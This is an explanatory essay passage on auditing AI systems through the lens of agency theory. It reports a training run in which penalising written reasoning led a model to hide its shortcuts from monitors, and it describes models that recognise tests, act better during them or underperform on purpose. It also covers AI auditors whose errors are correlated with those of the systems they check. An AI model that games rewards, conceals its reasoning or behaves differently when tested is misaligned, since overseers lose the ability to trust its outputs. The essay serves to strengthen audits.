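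An AI system in training doesn't get tired, so the proof doesn't carry over exactly. But training strengthens whatever raises the score, intended or not, which can have a similar effect. Google found an example in how its models reason. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other software can check it for signs of trouble. One sign is a plan to take a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

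Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from the company's products, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), discussion of shortcuts, measured by words associated with them, fell by 61 per cent. But signs of shortcuts in the answers rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

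If signs of shortcuts in the answers rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, a run that began with 100 shortcuts, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, would have ended with 126, about 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen mentions fall from 89 to about 80 and thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

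If an auditor reads a model's reasoning to look for misconduct, the developer has a motive to make that reasoning look clean. The easiest way is to reward or penalise the reasoning during training, which would destroy some of the auditor's best evidence. Before relying on the reasoning, the auditor should therefore ask whether the developer did this in any part of the training.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

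Managers behave better when they know somebody is watching. A financial auditor avoids this problem by examining invoices that the manager produced before knowing which ones the auditor would choose. But a test of an AI system produces new behaviour, which may differ from what the system does in ordinary use. Rauba and colleagues cite research in which models tried to infer whether they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour accordingly. Some models also underperform on purpose, which could hide a dangerous ability.

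Suppose an AI agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 10 per cent of its real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it will take shortcuts in only 1 per cent of the auditor's tests. Running more tests won't correct this underestimate, because it will only make the 1 per cent figure more precise.

Ordinary products can have this fault too. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose it by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Similarly, an auditor of an AI system can sample records of its real work or disguise tests as real work. But Volkswagen's engineers knew what the software did because they had designed it. An AI developer may have no such engineer to question, because a model can learn in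 training to behave differently during tests even if nobody intended it.

Good test results are harder to interpret when an AI system may recognize that it is being tested. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Customers would have more reason to rely on this result if an auditor could show that the models couldn't tell the tests from real work.

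### AI systems as auditors

Because AI systems work so fast, auditors increasingly use other AI systems to check them. This raises a problem of independence even when the auditor would lose no fees by reporting a bad result. Suppose an accounting firm with no ties to a developer examines the developer's systems with an AI agent that runs on a model from the same family. If the developer's model overlooks a certain kind of security flaw, the auditor's model may well overlook it too.

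*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three kinds of independence: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the auditee, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit would get a poor grade if a wholly independent firm used the auditee's model to conduct it. This rule is severe, since the firm could still notice a missing signature, but it would stop a company from advertising the auditor's financial independence without mentioning the shared model.

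The effect of shared errors is larger than one might expect. Suppose three AI checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent. If they are copies that make identical errors, all three miss the same 10 per cent, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Now suppose a shared cause, such as a gap in the data on which all three were trained, accounts for half of each checker's misses. Let γ be the chance that the shared cause hides a fault from all of them, and q the chance that a checker misses a fault on its own when the shared cause is absent. Each checker's total miss rate is γ + (1 − γ)q = 0.1. Half of that comes from the shared cause, so γ = 0.05 and q is about 0.053. The chance that all three miss a fault is

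γ + (1 − γ)q³ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. That is 50 times the rate for independent checkers. Adding a hundred more checkers of the same kind wouldn't bring it below 5 per cent, whereas just two checkers with independent errors would miss only 1 per cent together.

Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow this formula from engineers who study why backup systems fail at the same time as the systems they back up. They use it to estimate that a company's internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team and a second AI agent from the same family, would reveal only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. The estimate only illustrates the danger, because it depends on values they chose, including the assumption that 90 per cent of the second agent's misses have a shared cause.

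Using different model families helps, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families together provided about as much information as two independent judges. Some faults are hard for everyone to spot. In an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict.

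An auditor can measure the overlap by planting known faults. If she plants 1,000 and all three checkers miss the same 50 or so, they aren't independent. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so she should also have a person repeat the most important checks. A person can miss things too, but doesn't share a model's training data or filters.

### How much of the theory survives

The parts of agency theory that concern information apply fairly well to AI systems, and they don't depend on the system being greedy or afraid. Users and developers delegate to systems they can't fully observe, their instructions have gaps, and rewarding a system for measurable results may worsen its performance in ways they can't measure.

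The parts of corporate theory about incentives mostly don't apply to the AI system itself, which changes what an audit can achieve. An audit with a 30 per cent chance of catching the furniture company's manager, backed by a $100,000 fine, could deter him from the refit altogether. An audit with a 30 per cent chance of finding each fault in an AI system leaves about 70 per cent of the faults in place, because the prospect of an audit doesn't make the system more careful. Even the faults the audit finds do harm until somebody repairs them or withdraws the system.

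Developers and deployers, however, can lose money, customers and their reputation, so incentives still work on them. A developer is both an agent of the people who depend on it and the principal of its own AI system. How well it supervises the system is part of its own conduct, and an auditor can examine that with fairly traditional methods. For example, she could have found the penalty on written reasoning in Google's training run by reading the training settings, but she would have had to test the model to learn how the penalty had affected it.
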